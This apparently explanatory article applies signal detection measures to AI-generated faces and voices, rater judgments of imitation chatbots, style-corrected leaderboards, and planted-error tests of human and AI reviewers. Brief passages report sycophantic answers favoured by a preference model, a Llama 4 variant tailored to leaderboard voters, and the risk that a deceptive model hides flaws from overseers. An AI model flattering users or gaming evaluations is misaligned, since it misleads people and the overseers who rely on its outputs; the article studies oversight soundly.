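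An average d′ of zero can also occur when individual observers can tell real and AI-generated faces apart. The super-recognisers' individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.63, whereas guessing would have produced only about 0.2 if each of them had judged all 160 faces. Some of them must have noticed differences between the two kinds of face and interpreted them correctly, while others interpreted them the wrong way round.

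The training began with six synthetic faces with visible errors, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline. Participants then judged ten practice faces with feedback. Trained paid participants had a d′ 0.42 higher than untrained ones, and trained super-recognisers had a d′ 0.71 higher than untrained ones. The difference between those gains was not statistically significant. Trained participants also no longer leaned towards answering "real", but this does not explain the super-recognisers' gain, since their d′ and c imply that false alarms stayed near 37% while hits rose.

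Even after training, paid participants only reached chance. They may have learned a valid cue but kept following misleading ones, so the effects roughly cancelled out. The training also depends on visible errors, which are becoming rarer as generators improve. Gray and colleagues did not test how long the benefit lasts.

### Why a synthetic face can look more real

Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) named this effect in *AI Hyperrealism*. They drew on a standard theory that represents faces as points in a space, with the average face at the centre and distinctive faces further out. They proposed that StyleGAN2, the predecessor of StyleGAN3, produces faces too close to the centre because it reproduces the most common features of its training photographs. Such faces seem familiar, and people may take familiarity as a sign of a real person. About 69% of the training photographs showed White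 people, so the effect should be strongest for White faces.

Data from an earlier experiment by Nightingale and Farid fitted that prediction. People had judged 70% of White AI faces to be human, but only 52% of White human faces. For non-White faces, both figures were about 51%. Miller and colleagues then showed the White faces to 124 new participants and found a d′ of −0.49, where 0 is chance. Participants who made the most errors on AI faces tended to be the most confident.

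To find out which cues had misled the people judging whether the faces were real, researchers asked 610 others, who did not know that any of the faces were artificial, to each rate them on one of 14 qualities. The AI faces seemed better proportioned, more familiar and less memorable than the human ones, and the first group had treated all three qualities as signs of a real person. That group had correctly treated attractiveness and symmetry as signs of AI, but these cues influenced their judgments less.

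A statistical model that used only people's ratings of the faces classified 94% of the 200 faces correctly (a d′ of about 3.1), so people could evidently see what distinguished the AI-generated faces from the real ones. But unlike any single viewer, the model used the average of about 20 people's ratings for each quality and learned from labelled examples.

Averageness is the weak point in this account. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, used faces from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model, which makes images by gradually removing noise. They found no hyperrealism, and participants rated the synthetic faces slightly more distinctive than the real ones. The paper also cites evidence that averageness does not reliably predict how real a synthetic face looks.

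By contrast, Dunn, White and colleagues report in *Too good to be true* that synthetic faces are more average than real ones and that super-recognisers use this difference. Their 36 super-recognisers beat a typical sample by 15% and a group of motivated volunteers by 7%. Averageness may therefore be a feature of GAN faces rather than AI faces in general. The evidence that people misread proportions and familiarity is stronger, but it is correlational. None of these experiments altered a face's proportions to test whether people's judgements changed.

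### Portraits that most people recognised

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) report that people did far better in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*. The human judgments came from an online experiment that Kim and Kim (2026) describe in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*. Each participant judged 20 portraits, one at a time. Half were photographs from Flickr-Faces-HQ, and the other half were AI versions of such photographs, made with ChatGPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3.

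The 1,667 adults got 85% right on average. Those in their 20s got 88.5% right, with a d′ of 2.33, while those in their 60s got 66% right, with a d′ of 0.87. Every age group had a criterion near zero.

Kim and colleagues gave the same portraits to 19 AI models. In July 2026, two of them clearly exceeded young adults' sensitivity:

- OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a d′ of 3.13 and a c of 0.44. It caught 87% of the AI portraits and wrongly flagged 1 of 66 photographs.
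- Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had a d′ of 3.41 and a c of −0.97. It caught all 132 AI portraits but wrongly flagged 15 of the 66 photographs. With equal numbers of each kind, its accuracy was 88.6%, about the same as that of people in their 20s.

Kim and colleagues treat these biases as a weakness, which is right for their test, but other uses call for other criteria. Fable 5's criterion might suit a service that sends suspicious portraits to an expert, because among these images the model was never wrong when it passed one. The models may also have had an unfair advantage, since the test images were public and could have been in their training data.

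### What made the difference

*Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) shows how much accuracy depends on the choice of images. The study took StyleGAN2 faces from the collection that Miller and colleagues had used, but only those that 64% to 84% of earlier viewers had classified correctly. Only one of its 40 synthetic faces was White. Participants got 66% right, a d′ of about 0.8 if they favoured neither answer, although half of the hints accompanying the faces were wrong. This was well above chance, whereas people had scored below chance on a different selection of faces from the same generator.

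All the results below come from tasks that showed one face at a time, without special training:

| Study | Synthetic faces | Observers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | StyleGAN2, White faces only | 124 White US adults | −0.49 |
| Gray and colleagues | StyleGAN3, mostly White faces | 123 ordinary adults | About −0.5 |
| Gray and colleagues | StyleGAN3, mostly White faces | 63 super-recognisers | 0.02 |
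| Pearson and colleagues | StyleGAN2, chosen as fairly easy | 295 adults | About 0.8 |
| Ivory and colleagues | Adobe Firefly | 172 adults aged 18 to 30 | 0.85 |
| Kim and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 | 79 adults in their 60s | 0.87 |
| Kim and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 | 764 adults in their 20s | 2.33 |

The difference in generators probably explains much of the gap between the portrait study and the GAN studies. StyleGAN3 is a specialist model trained on the same collection that supplied the real faces, so its output is likely to share their lighting and framing. ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 each described a photograph and then made a new image from the description. About two thirds of Kim and Kim's participants said they had looked for a painting-like quality.

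Amy Dawel, a psychologist who worked on both the hyperrealism study and the super-recogniser study by Dunn and colleagues, similarly warns in Gilbert's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) that images from popular tools such as ChatGPT and DALL·E do not show how realistic the most advanced face generators have become. But even pictures made with these two tools can be hard to spot, as *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* found with images of celebrities.

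The observers and the procedure differed too. Kim and Kim recruited through social media, which may have attracted people interested in the subject, and gave them feedback on four practice portraits. Practice is unlikely to explain much, because Gray and colleagues' longer training raised d′ by at most about 0.7, far less than the gap of about 2.8. Age clearly matters, since people in their 20s and 60s judged portraits from the same pool.

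A d′ measures how well particular observers told AI faces from real ones in a particular set of images. The claim "People cannot detect AI faces" doesn't specify the observers or the images, so it is true of some combinations in the table and false of others.

### Generic voices and cloned voices

The face studies changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell which of these differences matters most. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) kept more of them fixed. Two groups of 50 listeners heard the same 40 human recordings, mixed with 40 AI-generated voices, and judged whether each voice was human. One group heard AI voices that imitated nobody in particular. The other heard clones of the 40 human speakers, which a commercial tool had made from about four minutes of each person's speech.

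| AI voices | AI voices called human | Human voices called human | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 41% | 81% | 1.30 |
| Clones | 58% | 62% | 0.10 |

Listeners could often recognise a generic voice as AI but had almost no ability to recognise a clone as AI. Both groups were somewhat reluctant to answer "AI" (c of about 0.4 and 0.3, with the AI voice treated as the signal).

The clones were not hyperrealistic, since listeners did not call them human more often than they did the real speakers. Reversing the listeners' answers would therefore not improve accuracy. The d′ for clones was not significantly different from zero, but it is probably slightly above zero. When Ivory and colleagues played the same clones to a larger sample of 172 people, d′ was 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.27). This corresponds to 54% correct, which is too low to protect people from fraudulent phone calls.

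For both experiments, Lavan and colleagues removed breaths, clicks and background noise from the human and AI voices. This made the comparison fair but may also have removed useful cues. They did not test trained listeners or automatic detectors, which might have done better.

Listeners also wrongly called 19% of the human recordings AI when the other voices were generic, and 38% of the same recordings when the other voices were clones. A false-alarm rate measured with crude fakes may therefore be too low once better fakes are in circulation.

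Ivory and colleagues had the same people judge faces and voices, and found no significant link between the two abilities (p = 0.053). They conclude that skill at detecting fakes may be specific to faces or to voices. But each person heard only 20 human voices and 20 clones. With so few recordings, chance alone would spread individual d′ scores by about 0.4, and the observed spread was 0.45. The differences between people's voice scores were therefore mostly noise, and the experiment had little chance of finding a link even if one exists.

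## Imitation models that raters judged as good as ChatGPT

People who rate chatbots usually just say which of two answers they prefer, unlike listeners who have to tell human voices from AI ones. These preferences mattered a lot in early 2023, when several groups had trained small, openly available language models on ChatGPT's answers and reported results close to ChatGPT itself. Vicuna's developers claimed their model had 90% of ChatGPT's quality, and many people in the technology industry came to believe that companies with closed models would soon lose their advantage.

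Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested this belief by building imitation models. They took existing models, mainly LLaMA, and trained them further on ChatGPT conversations and answers that people had posted online. Then 71 crowd workers compared the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which. Three workers judged each pair, choosing either answer or a tie, and the majority decided. The researchers left out coding prompts because crowd workers cannot reliably review code.

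Raters judged about 70% of the best imitation model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. That figure combines ties and wins, so it doesn't show whether raters preferred ChatGPT overall. ChatGPT won the other 30% of comparisons. If the imitation model also won 30% and tied 40%, raters favored neither model overall. If it won only 5% and tied 65%, they clearly preferred ChatGPT.

The imitation models did much worse on tests with known answers than the raters' judgments suggested. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 20% before the imitation training and 15% after, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Scores on exam questions (MMLU) and programming problems (HumanEval) did not improve either. In a 2024 version of the paper, Gudibande and colleagues added school mathematics and news summaries. The imitation model did not improve at mathematics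 but improved slightly at summaries.

| | LLaMA | After imitation training | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list where ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Includes a summary paragraph where ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |
| Natural Questions score (13-billion-parameter model) | 20 | 15 | 31 |
| News summaries, word overlap with a reference (same model) | 27.3 | 30.7 | 39.9 |

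In the first two rows, the ChatGPT column compares a second ChatGPT answer with the first.

The lack of a gain on Natural Questions is informative because the same LLaMA model's score rose to 27% when the researchers trained it on 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers of that type. The fall from 20% to 15% is harder to interpret. The test requires an exact match, so a model that had learned to chat might lose marks for its phrasing. But phrasing would not explain why the model also failed to improve on multiple-choice exam questions.

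### Good presentation, wrong facts

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the models had learned ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge, and that raters could see only the style. In signal detection terms, a rater forms one impression of how well an answer is presented and another of how likely it is to be false. Crowd workers can easily tell well-presented answers from badly presented ones. But if they don't know the subject and don't look things up, they will be about as suspicious of true answers as of false ones, so they can't reliably detect the imitation models' flaws, which are errors of fact.

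Before the imitation training, a rater who judged only presentation could have rejected many of LLaMA's bad answers, because the model often failed to follow instructions at all. Training on ChatGPT's answers improved the presentation without supplying the knowledge the model lacked. The same raters, judging the same way, would then catch a smaller share of its bad answers.

This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it directly. Nobody counted the factual errors in the 255 pairs of answers, so the share that raters caught is unknown. The benchmark questions also differed from the rated prompts, and the imitation models may have been better at everyday requests than at trivia. The paper gives one example in which ChatGPT answered a machine learning question mostly correctly, while the imitation model gave a completely wrong answer with the same layout and confident tone.

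The raters also noticed some differences beyond style. Their ratings rose when the researchers used a larger LLaMA model, which did better on the benchmarks too, although a larger model may be better at imitating style as well. Adding more imitation data, by contrast, soon stopped raising the ratings.

### Experiments that varied the style

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, came closer to measuring a hit rate. They had models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative. Crowd workers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and they marked errors in each output. The researchers checked a sample to estimate the true error rates.

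| Hidden instruction | Outputs in which crowd workers reported a factual error | Outputs in which the researchers found one | Highest possible hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The last column is calculated from the other two and assumes the researchers' figures are right. Of every 100 authoritative outputs, 24.6 contained a factual error, and crowd workers caught at most 2.2 of those, even if every error they reported was real. An output that passed their check therefore still had at least a 22.9% chance of containing a factual error, compared with 24.6% before the check.

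The researchers' sample was so small that the authoritative outputs may not really have contained more errors than the cautious ones. Their percentages match 14 flawed outputs out of 57 for the authoritative style and 6 out of 48 for the cautious one. But sampling error does not explain the crowd workers' low hit rate, which would still be at most 15% if the true rate of flawed authoritative outputs were only 15%, about the lowest that this sample makes plausible. A more serious worry is that the researchers knew their own hypothesis and may have been stricter than a neutral expert.

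The authoritative tone's effect on the crowd workers is less clear. It may have lowered their sensitivity or raised their criterion, and Hosking and colleagues do not report the false-alarm rate, which would help distinguish the two.

Carelessness does not fully explain the ratings. In a first experiment, some pairs included an answer to a different prompt, and crowd workers rated that answer lower more than 97% of the time. If each comparison is treated as a forced choice, this corresponds to a d′ of about 2.7 for detecting irrelevance. The workers also rated these answers as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Seeing that an answer was irrelevant evidently lowered their rating of its factual accuracy too.

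In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) made false answers as persuasive as they could. Sycophancy here means seeking a user's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a mistake. For each of 266 common misconceptions, the researchers generated 4,096 answers that agreed with it and selected the one rated highest by a preference model, a program that predicts which answer people will prefer. Crowd workers without internet access then chose between this answer and one that corrected the misconception and explained why it was wrong.

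People usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. They had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so flattery can't explain their mistakes. Some false answers convinced people who didn't know the subject.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model behind Claude 2, an AI assistant from 2023. The preference model was trained partly on human choices. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored the false answer above a correction with an explanation 45% of the time, which is a d′ of only about 0.2. Across all misconceptions, it scored the false answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Both kinds of correction were true, so the explanation accounted for much of the difference between the two rates.

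Agreement may add to the effect when the rater holds the belief. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports experiments in which users rated sycophantic answers as higher quality and were more willing to use them again. But people do not reward agreement indiscriminately. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three collections of human preferences and found that the preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, with many ties. The margins were often largest where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

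More knowledgeable raters can also rely on surface cues. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three academic researchers evaluated answers from four chatbots. They tended to treat length, formal structure and the number of references as signs of quality, even when the references were irrelevant or did not exist. In one case, a chatbot correctly said that a supposed UNESCO charter did not exist but then listed related changes as if they answered the question, and none of the three objected. The evaluators all belonged to the research team and judged answers to only 23 prompts, so the study does not show how common the problem is.

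### When style is what users want

The crowd workers' ratings of the imitation models had some value, because the models had become better at following instructions and produced less toxic text. Someone who wants a polite email or a clear packing list may get all they need from such a model. If typical users find two emails equally clear and pleasant, then the emails are equally clear and pleasant, because those qualities depend on how readers respond. But a tie like this is not evidence that the two models have equal knowledge.

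Developers of preference leaderboards, which rank models by users' votes, face this problem constantly. LMArena, which runs the best-known one, counts tone, formatting and emotional resonance as part of what people prefer, along with helpfulness. A ranking that ignored them would misrepresent voters' preferences. But people who use the ranking to judge accuracy need to know how much style affects it.

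### Correcting leaderboards for style

On LMArena's site, originally called Chatbot Arena, users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The standard way to turn such votes into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength, β, and predicts votes from the difference between strengths. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group then running the site added a term for style:

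log-odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B + γ × (style of A − style of B)

Style here is measured by an answer's length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. Each measure has its own coefficient γ, estimated from the votes. The corrected strengths indicate how the models would compare if their answers had the same style. Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, and the next largest was 0.031.

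Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (September 2025) introduced a leaderboard with a similar correction. Its users favoured longer answers. An answer 2,000 tokens (word fragments) longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won only 20%. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they associated the wait with careful thought. Scale AI therefore corrected for loading time as well.

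Both corrections changed the rankings considerably:

| Leaderboard | Model | Rank before correction | Rank after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, August 2024 | Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| Chatbot Arena, August 2024 | GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Chatbot Arena, August 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| SEAL Showdown, September 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 |
| SEAL Showdown, September 2025 | GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 |
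| SEAL Showdown, September 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 3 |

LMArena has since introduced a correction for sentiment too, after noticing that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive. Developers also tailored models to its voters. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 Maverick was customised for human preference. LMArena added the publicly released version and changed its policies. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes a related problem, in which companies tested models privately on the site and reported scores selectively.

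Correcting for length can remove part of a real advantage, because a longer answer may win by explaining more. LMSYS acknowledges this and proposes randomised trials to separate the effect of length from that of quality.

Correcting for style cannot reveal errors that voters missed. If factual mistakes don't affect the votes, they don't affect β either, with or without the style term. The imitation models' answers resembled ChatGPT's in length and in their use of lists, so the measured difference in style would be small and the correction would leave the near-tie almost unchanged. The difference in knowledge showed up only in tests with known answers.

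## Planted errors: measuring what reviewers miss

A scientific paper or a long AI-written report usually has no answer key, so a list of the flaws that reviewers found doesn't show how many they missed. Researchers can create an answer key by planting errors in material they believe is sound and recording where each one is. They then give reviewers a mix of altered and unaltered items without saying which are which. From the reviewers' flags, they can calculate both the hit rate, H, and the false-alarm rate, F.

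Planted errors help measure how much evidence a finding of no flaws provides. Suppose experts review a batch containing 100 of an AI's outputs and 20 planted errors, and they pass all 100 outputs. If they caught 18 of the 20 errors, the likelihood ratio of a pass is about 0.1, and an output that had a 20% chance of a flaw before review now has a chance of about 2%. If they caught only 2, the same pass leaves the chance at 18%.

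### Experts checking an AI's ratings

EduPanel (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) is a system of three AI agents that rates teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. In the study, 12 people with teaching experience first rated 12 videos on ten qualities without seeing the AI's ratings. In a second round, they saw each AI rating with its rationale, marked how far they agreed with it on a five-point scale, and could change their own rating. The researchers had altered some of the AI's ratings by at least two points. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but did not mention planted errors.

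The analysis used 26 planted errors and 80 AI ratings that were within one point of the reference answer. If an expert's agreement was 1 or 2 out of 5, that counted as a flag. The experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, so

d′ = z(0.44) − z(0.10) ≈ 1.1

c = −½[z(0.44) + z(0.10)] ≈ 0.7

likelihood ratio of a pass = 0.56/0.90 ≈ 0.62

A pass from one of these experts lowers a 20% chance of a flaw only to about 13%. Larger errors were easier to catch:

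| Planted rating differed from the original by | H | d′ | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Chance of a flaw after a pass (20% before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% | 0.7 | 0.79 | 16% |
| 3 points | 41% | 1.1 | 0.66 | 14% |
| 4 points | 55% | 1.4 | 0.50 | 11% |

Even when the AI's rating was at the wrong end of the scale, the experts let it pass almost half the time.

The experts could tell good ratings from bad ones to some extent, but they were reluctant to flag. With the same d′ and a neutral criterion, they would have caught about 71% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged about 29% of the correct ratings. Part of that reluctance comes from the scoring, which treated choosing the middle of the agreement scale as passing the rating. The estimate of sensitivity depends less on how the middle option is scored. Dong and colleagues also report an AUC of 0.77, which uses all five levels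 of agreement and corresponds to a d′ of about 1.0.

Some of the misses may have been differences of opinion. Teaching quality is partly subjective, and the experts' first-round ratings of the same quality in the same video typically varied by about a point. An expert who thought a video deserved the planted rating had no reason to object to it. The reference answers came from a single researcher, who had seen the AI's comments. The AUC hardly changed when the researchers used the experts' first-round ratings as the reference instead, but those ratings aren't independent ground truth, because they came from the people being tested.

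Doubting an AI rating rarely led the experts to change their own. They revised 21% of their ratings when the AI's rating was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without acting on it. That was mostly harmless here, because the experts had already given their own ratings and disagreeing with the AI was a good reason to keep them. It would matter more in a system where the AI's rating stands unless somebody changes it.

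### What journal reviewers miss

Medical journals tried the method on human reviewers much earlier. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper accepted by a medical journal, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports significantly changed this number. But the odds of recommending rejection were about half as high among reviewers who did not know who the authors were. Reviewers can therefore judge a paper more or less severely without reporting a significantly different number of problems.

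Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review, the trial used three papers, each with nine major and five minor planted errors, and between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper. Reviewers found an average of about 2.6 to 3 of the nine major errors, depending on the paper. For the paper with the lowest average, the standard deviation was 1.9. It would have been only about 1.4 if every reviewer had had the same chance of catching each error, so some reviewers were more perceptive or thorough than others.

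Hit rates of 25% to 33% are low partly because of what reviewers think their job is. A reviewer who finds two fatal problems in a paper with eight can recommend rejection without listing the other six. If reviewers catch each error independently with a probability of 25%, about 90% of them will find at least one of the eight. But if a paper has only one flaw, each reviewer would catch it just 25% of the time. Three reviewers together would catch it 58% of the time, if they don't all tend to miss the same things.

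Both trials counted the errors reviewers reported, which can't separate sensitivity (how well reviewers notice errors) from criterion (how serious an error must seem before they report it). A reviewer may notice a weakness and decide it isn't worth mentioning. Training doesn't seem to help much with either. A review by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, found that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

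### AI reviewers and the missing false-alarm rate

AI systems now review papers too, and researchers can test them on far more errors than they could ask human experts to look for. Two benchmarks from 2026 do this. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing text and others by deleting it. The best single system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The tests ran between March and June 2026, so newer models may do better.

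Litvak did not measure false alarms, so these scores can't be converted to d′. A system that objected to every sentence would catch all 100 errors even if it couldn't tell a flawed passage from a sound one. GPT-5.5's hit rate of 71% gives a d′ of about 2.6 if it wrongly objects to 2% of comparable sound passages, about 1.8 if it objects to 10%, and zero if it objects to 71%. Reviewer3 would also have a d′ of about 1.8 if it objected to only 1% of sound passages, so the difference between the best and worst systems could be entirely one of criterion.

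The number of comments suggests that the criterion does play a part. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, while Reviewer3 made 125, and systems that caught more errors generally commented more. Together, the 11 systems on Litvak's leaderboard caught 93 errors and made 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper, though many were presumably duplicates. Nobody knows how many of the comments were wrong, because the original papers had problems of their own, and a comment that doesn't match a planted error may still be correct.

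Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The best systems caught 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. They also ran every system on clean copies and report false-positive rates below 10% for most systems. Their false-positive rate is the share of a system's flags that were false, whereas F is the share of sound items that a system flags. A reviewer whose only comment is wrong has a false-positive rate of 100%, even though it flagged almost none of the paper.

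The "clean" copies were clean only in the sense that the researchers had planted no errors in them. Skepthical, the reviewer that Zubeldia and colleagues developed, raised 106 flags on the 15 clean astrophysics papers. A panel of AI models and automatic checks judged only about three of the flags clearly false, and it either confirmed the rest or couldn't settle them. Checking how often a system objects to a passage before an error is planted in it would give a usable F. Zubeldia and colleagues already have the reviews needed for this, and Litvak could get them by having the original papers reviewed.

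Their experiment does show how much a hit rate depends on the instructions. Claude Code, a general-purpose AI agent, caught 29% of the astrophysics errors when given a one-sentence prompt asking for a referee report. With a long, structured prompt, the same model with the same tools caught 61%. It also wrote scripts to check the numbers, which it could have done with the short prompt but didn't. So the first result was a poor measure of what the model could detect.

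OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 human reviews from machine-learning conferences, caught fewer than 2% of the errors even in machine-learning papers. It may have learned the style of reviews without learning how to check a paper, much as the imitation models learned ChatGPT's style. Its small size could also explain the result.

### Errors of omission

The seven errors that no system caught in Litvak's benchmark were all omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statements about pre-registration (publishing a study's plan in advance) and the assurance that the authors had reported all their measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without these statements, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

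Seven errors missed by every system is far more than chance would produce. If the 11 systems on the leaderboard had missed errors independently, all of them would have missed the same error about once in 6,500 cases. Some dependence is unsurprising, since several of the systems are versions of the same model, but the seven errors also have something in common, which makes them good candidates for a shared blind spot. Litvak does not say how many of the 100 errors were omissions, so the overall hit rate for omissions is unknown.

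Missing content is hard to notice because nothing on the page is wrong. A false number may contradict another number, but a paper with a deleted paragraph can still read well. To see the gap, a reviewer has to know what the paper should contain and check for it. Litvak cites AbsenceBench, a 2025 test in which language models did badly at finding what someone had removed from a document, even when they were given the original, which the AI reviewers did not have.

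Low sensitivity may not be the whole explanation. Many published papers lack a pre-registration statement, so a system may notice that one is missing and not report it. Asking the system directly whether the paper says it reports all measures would help distinguish these explanations. If it answers correctly, it could detect the omission but either had not looked for it or had not judged it worth reporting.

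Reminding human reviewers to use a checklist may achieve little. The Cochrane review found that emails reminding reviewers to check items on reporting checklists probably had little or no effect on how complete the papers' reporting was.

### Are planted errors like real ones?

A hit rate for planted errors applies to real errors only if the two are about equally hard to find. Planted errors may be easier to find, because an error inserted into finished work often clashes with the text around it, as when a changed figure in the abstract no longer matches the results table. An author who made the same mistake during the analysis would have carried it through the whole paper.

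Researchers also prefer to plant errors that they can verify. Dong and colleagues discarded candidate errors that experts could recognise only with knowledge from outside the video. But one of their videos contained a real error of this sort. It placed DNA replication in the first phase of meiosis, when replication happens before meiosis begins. All 12 experts accepted the explanation in the first round, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. EduPanel caught the mistake. This is a single case, chosen because all the experts had missed it, but it shows that a screened set of planted errors can leave out mistakes that reviewers need outside knowledge to catch.

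Planted errors can also be too hard. AI models caught nearly all the errors in Litvak's first, basic set, so Litvak replaced them with subtler ones. The score of 71 depends partly on how hard Litvak made the errors. Some may not be real flaws, since Litvak spot-checked the 100 errors rather than verifying each one by hand.

If planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the measured hit rate is an upper limit on the rate for real errors. Reviewers who miss most of the planted errors will miss most real ones too, but a high score proves little. If planted errors are harder to spot, a high score is reassuring, but a low one may understate how well reviewers catch real errors. The EduPanel experts' 44% hit rate is probably an upper limit for errors that require outside knowledge, so their passes are even weaker evidence against such errors than the likelihood ratio of 0.62 suggests.

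The overall catch rate also depends on the mix of errors. Zubeldia and colleagues planted four kinds in nearly equal numbers. On astrophysics papers, Skepthical caught 47% of the citation errors and between 74% and 82% of each other kind, for an overall rate of 71%. If 70% of the errors in real papers were citation errors and the rest were evenly divided, the same system would catch only about 56%. Nobody knows the real mix. Researchers could estimate it by counting the errors of each kind that reviewers report and correcting for how often reviewers catch that kind, but, as Litvak notes, this fails for kinds that no reviewer catches.

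Comparisons between reviewers who face the same errors are safer. In Zubeldia and colleagues' benchmark, the systems ranked in nearly the same order on subtle, clear and blatant errors, so the ranking probably doesn't depend much on how hard the researchers made the errors to spot.

### Using flaws that experts have annotated

In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tried to collect errors more like those that overseers of AI will face. They assembled five datasets of long answers to difficult questions. Each answer is labelled correct or flawed, and most of the flawed ones come with a note on where the error is or what is wrong.

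| Subject | Where the flaws came from | How the researchers confirmed them |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | GPT-4's own wrong answers | Exam answer key, with agreement from at least one of two clinicians |
| Surgery, law and Lojban (an invented language) | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 arguing for right and wrong answers | Two or three experts judged every sentence |
| Graduate-level science | Flawed solutions drafted by GPT-4, most of them revised by experts | Experts located the first error |
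| Mathematics, science and finance | Errors that GPT-4 inserted | The researchers reviewed and revised them |
| Programming | Bugs that GPT-4 inserted | Test cases that the program failed |

The first two rows contain mistakes that AI models made while answering or arguing, so they are much less artificial than planted errors. For the science questions, Recchia and colleagues asked experts to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert who could search the internet. Similarly, contractors in OpenAI's CriticGPT study planted subtle bugs in AI-written code. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that some artificiality remains and that a deceptive model might make different errors.

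The medical questions allow a comparison with EduPanel. In the 2025 version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues report how well individual clinicians judged GPT-4's answers. The paper treats a correct answer as the signal. If the flaw is the signal instead, clinicians had a hit rate of 44% and a false-alarm rate of 8%, for a d′ of about 1.3, a c of about 0.8 and a likelihood ratio of about 0.6. The EduPanel experts' results were almost the same, although they were judging planted errors in a different subject. The close match is partly coincidence, but it shows that low hit rates are not limited to planted errors. About 72% of the medical answers were flawed, as were 61% of those that a clinician passed.

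Recchia and colleagues also checked whether people who rejected an answer had found the real problem. Ordinary scoring would count a hit even if a rater flagged a flawed answer for a bad reason. Clinicians described the same error as the annotators in only 34% of the flawed medical answers. The best AI model did so in 80%, so most of these errors were detectable.

Planted-error tests may also overstate the hit rate in everyday work, because people tend to flag more readily when flaws are common and may behave differently when they expect many. Dong and colleagues altered 34 of EduPanel's 120 ratings, probably a much higher proportion of serious errors than an overseer would normally meet. The medical dataset offers mixed evidence. Partway through, the researchers told the annotating clinicians that the model got only about 20% of these questions right. One clinician, who had judged questions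 throughout, then agreed with the model less often (58% of the time, down from 69%). The agreement rate of the other clinicians, who had divided the same questions among themselves, did not change. The questions also changed after the announcement, so even the first clinician's drop may have another cause.

Expert annotation can record only the flaws that somebody noticed. Clinicians often disagreed about the medical questions, and Recchia and colleagues set aside 97 of the 319 because neither clinician had chosen the official answer. In the surgery, law and Lojban arguments, the experts disagreed about 18% of the sentences. The researchers left those sentences out of their tests, though they may include many of the flaws that are hardest to see. If all the annotators miss a flaw, the sentence counts as correct, and a rater who spots the flaw is scored as raising a false alarm. Planting avoids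 this problem because whoever plants an error already knows about it, which is the only reason Litvak knew about the seven omissions.

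## Teachers who let a wrong AI grade stand

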